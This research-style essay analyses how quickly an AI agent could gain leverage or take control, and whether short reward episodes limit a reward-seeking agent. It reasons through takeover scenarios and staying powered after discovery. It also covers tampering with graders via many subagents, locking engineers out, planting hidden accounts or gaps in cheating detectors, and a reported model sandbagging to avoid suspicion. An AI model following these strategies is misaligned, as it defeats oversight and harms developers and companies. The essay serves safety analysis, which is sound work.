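Most of the leverage an agent can gain within hours comes from things other people have already built, such as a company's network, a bank's reserves or a finance chief's authority. Building them from scratch takes weeks, months or years, and faster thinking shortens only part of that time.

### Waiting sets a lower bound

Suppose a company asks an agent to develop a bicycle lamp. The design takes 200 hours of work at human speed, and a factory then needs ten days, or 240 hours, to make and deliver a prototype. A human designer who never slept would finish the project in 440 hours. An agent that thinks 50 times as fast would finish the design in 4 hours but still wait 240 hours for the factory. The project would take 244 hours in total, which is only 1.8 times as fast.

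If *H* is the hours of thinking at human speed, *s* is how many times faster the agent thinks, and *W* is the external waiting time on the critical path, the project takes

*W* + *H* / *s*

hours, assuming the agent can't do the thinking while it waits. However large *s* becomes, the total never falls below *W*. An infinitely fast agent would save only four more hours on the lamp. A plan with ten days of waiting on its critical path can't finish within a one-day window, however clever the agent is.

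Waits add up when each attempt depends on the result of the one before. If the first two lamps leak and the third works, the agent waits 720 hours, or a month. A better designer might need only one prototype, so intelligence can shorten the total wait by reducing the number of attempts, but it can't shorten the wait for a single attempt.

### Goods and factories

How long it takes to get a physical product depends mostly on whether someone has it in stock. A shop may deliver a laptop tomorrow, but a large power transformer takes an average of 128 weeks, or almost two and a half years, according to a 2025 survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, cited in Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Shipping heavy goods by sea between China and Europe can add a month or more.

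Robots would let an agent do physical work without people, but there are few of them. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* puts the average doubling time of robot production at about three years, with large differences between types. Production can't grow much faster than that until new factories open. The supply of one component, a high-precision gear, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the current level. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

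Some researchers expect advanced AI to speed this up a lot. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could first raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers, and that the number of robot factories could then double about once a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates a similar doubling time using US government data on what each industry buys from the others.

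Both estimates assume AI that can do all the mental work people do, and the second also assumes machines that do all the physical work. Even then, a thousandfold increase would take about ten years, because it requires ten doublings. *The Industrial Explosion* also describes a later stage in which tiny machines build things on a very small scale. These machines might work much faster, but someone would have to invent them first.

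### Data centres and electricity

An agent that needs more computing power than it can rent or steal would have to build a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years across the big projects Epoch AI follows. The fastest project that Quartz (2026) lists is Colossus 2, built in Memphis by Elon Musk's xAI. It aimed to reach one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power plant, in 12 months.

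Getting electricity to a data centre often takes longer than putting up the building. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* reports that the shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most of the United States, but a power connection takes an average of four years. In 2022 the connection took 12 to 18 months.

A data centre can open in one year despite a four-year average wait for power, partly because developers can request power long before construction starts. Epoch AI counts the one year from the start of construction, while the four-year wait starts when the developer first asks the electricity company for power. Some developers also install their own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

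These waits can overlap. If the shell takes 24 months and the power connection 48, a developer who starts both at once waits 48 months, not 72. An agent might be better than people at ordering everything at the right moment, which would save a lot of time on a badly planned project. But once every wait starts as early as possible, more planning does not shorten the project.

### Training a new model

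Training time depends on how much computation a model needs and how many chips the developer has. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it used about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training stage of its V3 model in 2024, which took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Ten times as many chips would cut that to five or six days if they could all exchange data fast enough, but an agent would have to get control of more than 20,000 chips in one place and keep its use of them secret.

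Adjusting an existing model takes much less computation than training one from scratch, and a small change may take only hours. An agent can also get help by starting more copies of itself. It therefore has little reason to train a new model within a short window, unless it needs abilities that no available model has.

### Experiments on living material

Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them involve waiting that more analysis can't eliminate. Laboratory work on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and studies of people often take years.

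*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the pace of laboratory work. The trial tested whether AI helps people with little experience, and gave each of its 153 participants 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, over eight weeks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was well within what chance would produce.

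Participants with AI tended to get further through the steps, and newer models may help more than those of mid-2025. The trial also tested beginners, not experts with a well-equipped team. But only 9 of the 153 participants finished within the eight weeks, and getting advice from AI in seconds did little to change that.

### Office and legal authority

How quickly anyone can gain public office depends on the law and the election calendar. An agent would normally need a person to hold the office on its behalf, and that person would have to win an election or persuade someone to appoint them. The agent could write every campaign speech in an afternoon and still have to wait for election day. In Britain in 2024, the general election took place six weeks after the prime minister announced it. The United States elects a president only every four years.

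Building trust within an institution can take just as long. Jia Tan needed more than two years to earn enough trust to gain control of XZ Utils.

Institutions can move much faster in a crisis. In March 2020, Britain's Parliament took six days to pass the Coronavirus Act, which gave ministers wide emergency powers. Those powers went to people already in office, so a newcomer would have gained nothing from the speed, though an agent with influence over a minister might have gained a lot.

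### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers the best-known general account of these delays in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and names five things that limit the benefit:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
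- **Missing data.** Physicists have plenty of theories about particles but too few measurements to choose between them. A cleverer physicist would have the same problem.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments slow down changes that would work technically.
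- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. But he expects it to make biology only about ten times as fast, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and he doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one. By the formula for the lamp, a tenfold speedup from almost unlimited thinking means that about a tenth of the original time is waiting that the AI can't remove.

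He is writing mainly about benefits, but his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses the same definition of powerful AI to discuss risks. Most of the limits, such as how fast cells grow, apply whether an agent is helpful or malicious.

How much constraints from people slow an agent down depends partly on whether it obeys the law. Amodei points out that an AI with good aims would not want to break laws or harm anyone, and leaves AI with bad aims for discussions of risk. An agent that ignores the law can skip an approval that takes a year, but it then has to hide what it's doing, which may slow it down in other ways. It also still has to wait for people whose help it needs.

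### Ways round the waiting

Critics of this account argue that many delays are shorter than they look because an agent can often wait for several things at once. Instead of making three lamps one after another, it could order three different designs on the same day and test them all ten days later. This reduces the wait from 30 days to 10, as long as the agent can think of the second and third designs without seeing how the first one fails. Amodei accepts that much parallel work may be possible, but he thinks experiments still need a certain number of rounds because the agent learns something from each round that it couldn't have worked out in advance.

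An agent can also buy a service instead of building it. A new data centre takes a year or more to build, but a customer with an account can rent part of an existing one in minutes. The agent can buy only as much as someone is willing to sell, and a very large order may attract attention.

People can often work faster when given a reason. Amodei notes that regulators approved the new Covid vaccines in nine months, much faster than usual, and he believes that two months might have been enough. Money can also buy overtime at a factory or a seat on the next flight. These changes may shorten a year's work to two months, but they rarely shorten it to a few hours.

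Replacing a physical step with a digital one may save the most time. If a simulation could accurately predict how the lamp behaves in the rain, the agent would need no prototype, and the ten days would become a few minutes of computing. But somebody has to check the simulation against real lamps before the agent can rely on it. Engineers have already done this kind of checking for many electronic circuits, so an agent can use their work immediately. Amodei mentions better biological simulations as something AI may develop over several years.

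One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that nobody can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be avoided. That seems right about any one bottleneck, but a plan that has to finish in hours must avoid every long wait on its critical path. If a plan has five such waits, and each independently has a 50% chance of having a shortcut, the chance that all five have one is about 3%.

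But an agent can consider many plans. If it thinks of 100 like this, about three should have a shortcut for every wait, assuming the shortcuts are independent. An agent that is free to choose its goal will therefore avoid most of the waiting by picking one that needs little, such as copying a database. The lower bound matters much more for an agent that needs one particular thing, such as a new factory or a working medicine.

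### Holding control after people find out

An agent that takes over a data centre doesn't have to build it, but the people who run the building can still cut the power. To keep control after they find out, the agent needs them to be unable or unwilling to cut it. It might make itself hard to remove by spreading to many places, or threaten to destroy something valuable. Over months, it would also need someone to repair the machines and keep the electricity on.

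*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, explores how a government might respond to AI agents outside anyone's control. It describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior US security officials. The officials first learned of a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer networks around the world.

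Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. Many believed the government lacked the means to deal with such an attack. They thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if AI agents were behind it, because the agents had already spread so far.

The week is part of Smith and colleagues' scenario, so it isn't evidence of how long a real government would take to identify an attacker. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were, but a government deciding whether to retaliate against another country needs to identify the attacker first.

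### How long a takeover might take

Published accounts of how AI could gain decisive power over people differ on how long it would take, largely because they differ on what the AI would have to do. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer summarises a RAND study he led on whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate climate change. His team concluded that an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep running when no people were left to support it.

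Vermeer doesn't say how long "long enough" is, but one of the scenarios allows a rough estimate. Heating the planet until nobody could live on it would take a few hundred million tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases, somewhat less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year. A secret industry as large as the world's plastics industry would therefore need most of a year to make them, on top of the years needed to build it. The AI would also need time to prepare to run without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to the study, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died.

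The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies and publicises such risks, argues in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, that extinction is the wrong test because conquerors rarely kill everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI might likewise need only to show its strength and weaken people's ability to resist. It could steal money and hire people to do physical work. Once it had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

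This is a good objection to using extinction as the measure of danger, but the example is weaker evidence of speed. Germany defeated the Netherlands in five days with an army it had spent years building, and its troops then occupied the country for five years. An AI without an army would have to give people some other reason to give in.

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a faster scenario in which an AI secretly prepares industrial bases, recruits people and uses false intelligence to set major powers against each other. The AI then releases engineered diseases and uses its bases to grow faster than what remains of human governments.

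| Account | Time | What happens before or during it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American (Vermeer) | Not given | The AI gains control of physical systems, wins people's help and learns to run without them |
| *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* | Not given for control, unlimited afterwards | The AI weakens resistance and hires people |
| Smith and colleagues | About a week from the attack to identifying its source | The agents enter systems that people have already built |
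| Clymer | About two years | Developers create a much more powerful AI, which then builds up industry and recruits people |

Much of the difference between Clymer's two years and the RAND exercise's week comes from where they start. Clymer's story begins before its most powerful AI exists, while the exercise begins with an attack already under way. The exercise also stops with the attack unresolved, while Clymer's story continues until the AI controls the few people left alive.

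These accounts give little reason to expect that an agent starting with nothing could achieve a lasting takeover within hours. But they are scenarios and arguments, and most of the delays in them are assumptions. The shortest times assume that the AI uses existing systems that people have already connected to computers it can reach. If people give agents routine control of power stations, factories and robots, an agent may not need years to build its own, and the main question will be how quickly people can take back control.

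### Starting a process and finishing it

An agent can start a slow process within a short window and still benefit from it, provided it doesn't need the result before the window closes. A new transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive, so ordering one doesn't help an agent that needs it now to power the computers it runs on. But if the agent's goal is only to have the transformer built, it can place the order in a minute and leave the rest to the manufacturer, without having to be there during the wait.

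An agent that cares only about its current episode may have no reason to start such a process, but a schemer might, and so might an agent working for a criminal. Either could hire a contractor, schedule a payment for next month or leave a hidden account for a later agent to use. The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 left a stolen key in their files, and other agents used it six days later.

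A process can finish without the agent only if it needs no further decisions or if somebody else makes them. A contractor who has a question about the order will write to the customer, and may stop work if nobody answers. Another copy of the agent could reply, if it knows about the plan and still has access to the right email account. Processes that run by themselves, such as a program that deletes files on a set date, don't have this problem.

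The long wait also gives people time to find the process and stop it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that someone notices a suspicious order and cancels it. The chance that the order survives *n* weeks is

0.98ⁿ

which is 85% after eight weeks but only about 8% after 128. An order that looks like normal business might have a much lower weekly risk. At 0.2%, it would survive 128 weeks about 77% of the time.

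Stopping the agent is therefore only part of the response. If an agent has had access to a company's accounts for an hour, staff also need to check what it ordered, whom it hired and what it scheduled for later. They may have months to find an order for an electrical transformer, but only hours to find a program set to delete their backups at midnight.

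## Does a short episode limit what a reward-seeking agent can gain?

An agent that wants only a high score on its current episode has no reason to start a plan that pays off later. If its episodes are also short, that seems to rule out most ways of taking power from people. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent values only reward on the current episode.
2. The episode is short.
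3. An agent can gain little leverage in a short time.
4. Without a lot of leverage, seizing control doesn't pay.
5. Such an agent is therefore much less dangerous than one with long-term goals.

Most of this argument comes from Carlsmith, who makes it especially about agents with short episodes. Redwood Research applies it to an AI that gets its reward after building one training environment (a practice task with its own grader). Such an AI probably couldn't permanently disempower people before the reward arrives.

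Carlsmith also expects such an agent to be less ambitious. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, everywhere and forever, can always use more power, but one that has to make three to five paperclips by five o'clock can get over 99% of what it wants without taking anything from anyone. A reward-seeker might even help its developers. For example, it would report another AI's takeover plan if it learned of the plan and reporting it would raise its score.

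Both sources qualify the argument. Carlsmith writes that it applies less the longer the episode is. He adds that an agent could fake good behaviour or even attempt a takeover to get its reward, "especially if the episode in question is quite long". Redwood Research thinks reward-seekers that are far more capable than humans would pose "enormous loss-of-control risk", though less than schemers would. It also warns that its analysis is speculative and that "much of it might turn out to be wrong".

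### Whose reward the agent wants

A reward-seeking model may also seek reward for episodes other than its own. People write about Claude or GPT-5.5 as one thing, however many copies are running, and models learn from that writing before reinforcement learning begins. A model that learns to treat itself the same way may seek high scores for every copy with its weights.

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a program that detects cheating in future training runs. An *on-episode* reward-seeker writes the best detector it can, because that earns a good score in the current episode. A *beyond-episode* reward-seeker might leave a gap in the detector so that later copies of the model can cheat.

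Carlsmith's definition excludes models that seek reward beyond the episode, so such models don't refute the argument. But nobody can rely on the argument for a particular model without knowing how far into the future that model wants reward.

Training discourages beyond-episode reward-seeking when episodes affect one another. If two copies work on the same code and each gets its own score, a copy lowers its own score by spending its time helping the other, so training makes that behaviour rarer. If episodes never affect one another, on-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers behave alike and earn the same scores, so training can't favour either. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might also learn to hide its wider goal during training to keep it.

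The evidence doesn't settle which kind of model results from training. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Changing what this version believed about the grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. This large effect doesn't show whose score the model is trying to raise. Testing that would require letting the model trade its own score for another run's. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did risk their scores to help others, but many of them thought they had little to lose.

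Redwood Research points out that a reward-seeker that also has even a small desire for long-term power might plant something for later use, if doing so barely reduces its reward and is unlikely to get it caught.

Motives may also change during use. An agent that has always sought reward may realise that nobody is scoring it any more, and it's hard to predict what it would want then. Redwood Research worries that one copy might adopt a long-term goal and pass it on through shared notes. It cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as an example of a trait spreading this way. This is weak evidence, though, because a nickname is much easier to pass on than a goal.

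### Working for someone else's plan

An ambitious AI or a human criminal could carry out a long plan using many agents that each care only about their own episode, by promising them high scores for small pieces of work. Medieval masons could likewise work on a cathedral for their wages without caring whether anyone would finish it. Redwood Research thinks such a promise would be credible from anyone who seemed likely to gain control, because giving out high scores would take almost no resources.

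An on-episode reward-seeker would accept an offer only if the reward counted towards its current episode. A promise to raise its score next month might mean nothing to it. But if it cares about the final score in the developer's records, raising that score later is as good as raising it today.

Redwood Research also considers an agent that is even more short-sighted and cares, at each step, only about the rewards that follow that step. Reinforcement learning calls their total the *return*:

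Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the developer gives one score at the end and doesn't discount it (γ = 1), the return at every step equals that score. The agent then has the same aim at every step and behaves like any other on-episode reward-seeker. When the return differs between steps, the agent's aims at those steps can conflict.

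An agent this selfish would find it hard to cooperate even with itself at later steps. The problem resembles a philosophical puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will take a traveller stranded in the desert to town if he pays on arrival. A selfish traveller has no reason to pay once he is in town, so a driver who can predict this leaves him in the desert. Similarly, an agent that gained control of the scoring system at a later step would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier steps that made this possible, so it would have no reason to help at those earlier steps.

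Redwood Research still calls cooperation across episodes "a serious concern". The traveller has to give up real money, but an agent that controls the scoring system gives up almost nothing by rewarding its helpers, so even a slight inclination to return favours would be enough to make it do so.

Selfishness also works against such plans, because each agent would prefer the others to take the risks. A reward-seeker that monitors other agents has good reason to report them if reporting raises its own score. Having one reward-seeker monitor another is therefore safer than having one schemer monitor another. This stops working when the monitor expects to score higher by staying silent, for example because the developers couldn't recognise the attack even if the monitor pointed it out.

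### How short an episode really is

Redwood Research's argument depends on the number of steps in an episode rather than clock time, because it's hard to take over in a small number of actions. At one step every five seconds, an agent takes 720 steps in an hour, and 100 subagents take 72,000 in total. But at most 720 of those steps can happen in sequence, so the extra agents help much less with a plan in which each step depends on the last.

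Developers don't fully control an episode's length either. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that in older forms of reinforcement learning, the environment normally ends the episode, as when a game is over. A language model usually ends its own episode by producing an end-of-answer marker, so the length depends on what the model has learned to do.

Developers can train a model to control the length of its output. One method, ThinkPrune, gives no reward to an answer that exceeds a set number of tokens, and lowers the limit as training goes on. Another, LCPO, rewards correct answers but penalises the model for departing from a length given in the prompt. Both methods measure length in tokens, not minutes, and an agent that starts a six-hour computation and waits for it generates almost no text in that time.

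Developers also have reasons to train on longer episodes, because customers want agents that can finish long projects. But training on very long episodes is slow. If each episode takes a month and the developer waits for the results before each update, the developer can update the model only 12 times a year, however many copies run in parallel. For this reason, Carlsmith doubts that anyone would use many year-long episodes to train a model to raise a company's yearly profit.

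The agent's belief about how long the episode is also matters. A model trained on one-hour tasks might later spend six months managing a company's software. Redwood Research thinks a takeover becomes a much more plausible strategy if the model regards all that work as one episode. The model might instead keep treating each small task as an episode, because that is what it learned in training.

An agent's motive can also outlast its task. Carlsmith describes a model that wants nobody ever to edit the database entry that records its score. Such a model would have a reason to guard the database forever, even if it earned the score in ten minutes. He doesn't think this quite counts as on-episode reward-seeking, but it is close enough that a developer could easily confuse the two.

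### What fits into an hour

The claim that an agent can gain little leverage in a short time depends a lot on what kind of leverage it needs.

| Time | What an agent may gain or destroy | What it usually needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Control of more machines on a network, a deleted database, money from a flawed smart contract | A working password, existing permissions or a flaw that is quick to find |
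| Hours | Copies of a company's data, control of an undefended network, a fraudulent payment by an employee | A way in, or bank accounts ready to receive the money |
| Days | Access to a company with slow responders, cash from a share sale, a vote with a compulsory delay | An existing account or deposit, and nobody who intervenes |
| Weeks to years | A trusted position, a new factory or data centre, public office, power that survives a determined response | Mostly external waiting time, which faster thinking can't remove |

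The claim that a short episode limits what an agent can gain is false for access to computers and many kinds of damage, and sometimes for money. It's much more plausible for control that people can't take back. Gaining administrator rights in half an hour doesn't give an agent the ability to keep them when the company's engineers disconnect the machines.

A defender of the argument could reply that nearly everything in the top two rows depends on luck or on someone else's preparation. An attacker with an hour to spare can choose any poorly protected target, but a reward-seeker wants only its score, so control of a company is worthless to it unless that company has something that affects the score. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator rights there, but nothing they took is known to have raised a score.

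This reply strengthens the argument, but only for systems unrelated to the score. The program that grades the agent may be running on a machine the agent can already reach.

### Controlling the score

An agent may need very little leverage to change its grade, far less than it would need to seize control of a country. Scoring an agent involves collecting a record of what it did, judging that record and storing the result. The agent could delete a damaging entry from the record, mislead the judge or change the stored number. Carlsmith points out that reward-seekers might care about different parts of this process. One that wants a favourable judgement would gain nothing from changing the stored number if the judge still disapproved.

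Models already do some of this on a small scale. Redwood Research lists models that write the expected answers to a test directly into their code or play down problems in their work. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The case shows that a model can combine cheating with concealment inside a single task, without needing power over anyone, though it doesn't show that Mythos wanted reward for its own sake.

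So it isn't true that seizing control pays only with a lot of leverage, if control of the score counts. But an agent that can secure its score so cheaply also has less reason to attempt anything larger. Suppose an agent expects 70 points out of 100 for honest work. It could also tamper with the grader, with a 90% chance of getting 100 points and a 10% chance of getting none, or try to take over the whole company, with a 5% chance of 100 points:

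| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 70 |
| Tampering with the grader | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| Taking over the company | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |

The agent tampers with the grader. A takeover would be the best choice only if its chance of success were above 90%, and even then the agent would gain at most 10 extra points.

A schemer, by contrast, might value control of the company a thousand times as much as anything it could get by behaving well. A 5% chance of gaining control could be worth taking, unless waiting would improve the odds. This difference is the best argument that a reward-seeker is less dangerous, and it depends on the limit on what a reward-seeker can gain, not on the length of the episode.

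By the same calculation, the conclusion fails when the task is impossible and the agent can't reach the grader. Honest work and tampering are then both worth nothing, so a 5% chance of success is the best option left. An on-episode reward-seeker also has no reason to fear being caught after the score is final. Redwood Research expects such agents to make brazen attempts to rescue a failing episode. Impossible tasks played a large part in the Hugging Face attack, though most of those agents seem to have been looking for information about the scorer.

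A very capable agent is another exception. People are unpredictable, and someone might notice the tampering and correct the score. If the agent could disempower everyone involved with near certainty, that might be the most reliable way to protect its 100 points, even though it has no other use for the power.

Redwood Research shares some of the scepticism about whether such a modest goal would lead an agent to take over the entire world, but thinks a sufficiently capable reward-seeker would be at high risk of doing so. It cites an earlier essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, in which developers train a hypothetical AI called Alex to be good at many tasks and to behave in ways human evaluators find acceptable, and Alex ends up trying to overthrow people. The essay describes that exact story as very unlikely, but argues that a more realistic version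 would end in much the same way unless one of the essay's three main assumptions were wrong.

If the agent could get 95 points honestly, tampering would no longer be worthwhile. Redwood Research suggests that developers could therefore give reward-seekers most of what they want as long as the agents appear to cooperate. It calls the idea speculative and warns that doing this might make the agents less useful.

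### One hour and 100 subagents

Suppose a developer asks an agent at 2 p.m. to speed up a program that plans delivery routes. At 3 p.m. an automatic grader will measure the program's speed and give a score out of 100, which ends the episode. The agent cares only about this score. It has 100 subagents, each ten times as fast as a person, so they can do up to 1,000 hours of human work before the deadline, or 25 working weeks.

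| Option | Possible by 3 p.m.? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the program honestly | Yes | About 70 |
| Find and exploit a flaw in the grader | Perhaps | Up to 100 |
| Persuade the developer to raise the score | Only if the developer replies in time | Up to 100 |
| Break into another company | Perhaps | None, unless the company has the grader's code |
| Steal money | Perhaps | None, unless the money buys something useful within the hour |
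| Leave a hidden account for later | Yes | None |
| Take lasting control of the developer's company | Almost certainly not | No more than tampering would achieve |

The subagents are most useful for attacking the grader. If 100 subagents each try a different idea with a 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one works, or less if they tend to miss the same flaws. The agent can also do honest work while it looks for a way to cheat. It can assign 20 subagents to the program and 80 to the grader, then hand in the honest work if the 80 find no flaw.

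Most of the worrying options don't raise the score. A schemer might think a hidden account was the most valuable thing it could get in that hour, but a pure on-episode reward-seeker wouldn't spend any steps on getting one. The short episode therefore rules out many dangerous plans for the reward-seeker, as we would expect from Carlsmith's argument.

But the short episode also makes control easier to keep. Suppose a subagent changes the score at 2:50 and sets off an alert. An engineer could correct the score before 3:00, so the agent locks all the engineers out of their accounts. The lockout only has to last ten minutes, whereas to stay in control for ten years, the agent would have to survive everything people tried against it.

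If the developer instead waited until the next morning to finalise the score, the incentivised episode would last until then. The agent would have to keep its tampering hidden or keep the engineers out until morning, which is harder, but it would also have all night to work on it.

### Harm that outlasts the motive

At 3:01 the engineers are still locked out. The agent no longer has any reason to keep them out, but it has no reason to let them back in. If it changed the passwords to random ones and didn't save them, the company may need days to recover.

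The length of time an agent cares about doesn't limit how long the effects of its actions last. An agent that wants a high score at the end of a short episode may delete the only copy of a log that shows it cheated, or send a customer's private data to an outside service that helps it finish faster. Nobody can undo the deletion or the disclosure, even though the agent never wanted a permanent effect.

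A short-sighted agent can be more destructive than a schemer. Suppose one way of finishing the task earns 91 points but destroys a year of customer records, and another earns 90 points and destroys nothing. A pure on-episode reward-seeker chooses the first because it gives the records no weight. A schemer that hoped to use the company's systems later might protect them.

Nothing directs these by-products towards lasting power, however. Carlsmith compares software written to impress a supervisor who can't program with software written to steal from the company. A careless supervisor might accept both, but the first is likely to have ordinary faults, while the second has a fault exactly where it does the most harm. Accidental damage is therefore less likely to leave an AI in control, though it can be very large.

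Redwood Research is more worried about slower harm. It compares the work of reward-seekers to a Potemkin village, an impressive facade with nothing behind it. Suppose an agent tests whether a new AI model is safe, and its grader rewards reports that look thorough and reach a clear conclusion. The agent leaves out a confusing result that would have taken hours to explain, and it gets a high score that afternoon. A year later, the developer gives the new model control of something important, partly because of that report.

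An agent can do this kind of harm without leverage, because its developers choose to act on its work. Redwood Research suspects that the problem would affect safety research more than work on making AI more capable, because developers can usually measure whether a new model performs better but can't easily measure whether a safety argument is sound. Developers might then build more powerful systems faster than they learn to control them. The argument from short episodes doesn't address this danger because it only covers agents that try to seize control.

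### Longer episodes and longer goals

A longer episode gives an on-episode reward-seeker more time to gain leverage. Training on longer episodes may also be more likely to produce an agent with long-term goals. Carlsmith considers a model trained on month-long episodes. If this model seeks reward on the episode, it has a reason to support any attempt to control its reward that will succeed within the month, so its behaviour begins to resemble a schemer's.

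Even so, training on month-long episodes puts no more direct pressure on a model to care about the following year than training on five-minute episodes does. Both penalise a model for giving up reward within the episode to gain something later, though a model with longer-term aims can avoid the penalty by hiding them and earning the reward anyway.

Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make long-term goals at least somewhat more likely. A model that has to plan a month ahead gets used to thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. If a long-term goal appears for some other reason, the model already has most of the skills and habits it needs to pursue it. He also has a hunch, which he says he can't justify, that a model that cares about the next month would more easily come to care about the indefinite future than one that cares about the next five minutes. He offers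 no experiment for either claim, so neither deserves much confidence.

Short episodes can produce long-term goals by accident, as with the model that learns to collect gold coins forever. Developers may also use short episodes to create such goals deliberately, because they can't wait a year to see whether each decision was profitable. They can instead reward the agent every Friday for decisions that look likely to raise next year's profit.

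An agent trained this way might learn only to impress whoever gives the reward on Friday. But if the judgements are good enough, it might come to care about next year's profit itself, a goal that extends far beyond its one-week episode. Carlsmith points out that the developers might also struggle to tell which long-term goal they had created. On a Friday, a plan that will make the company rich honestly can look the same as one that will make it rich by harming other people, so the developers would reward both.
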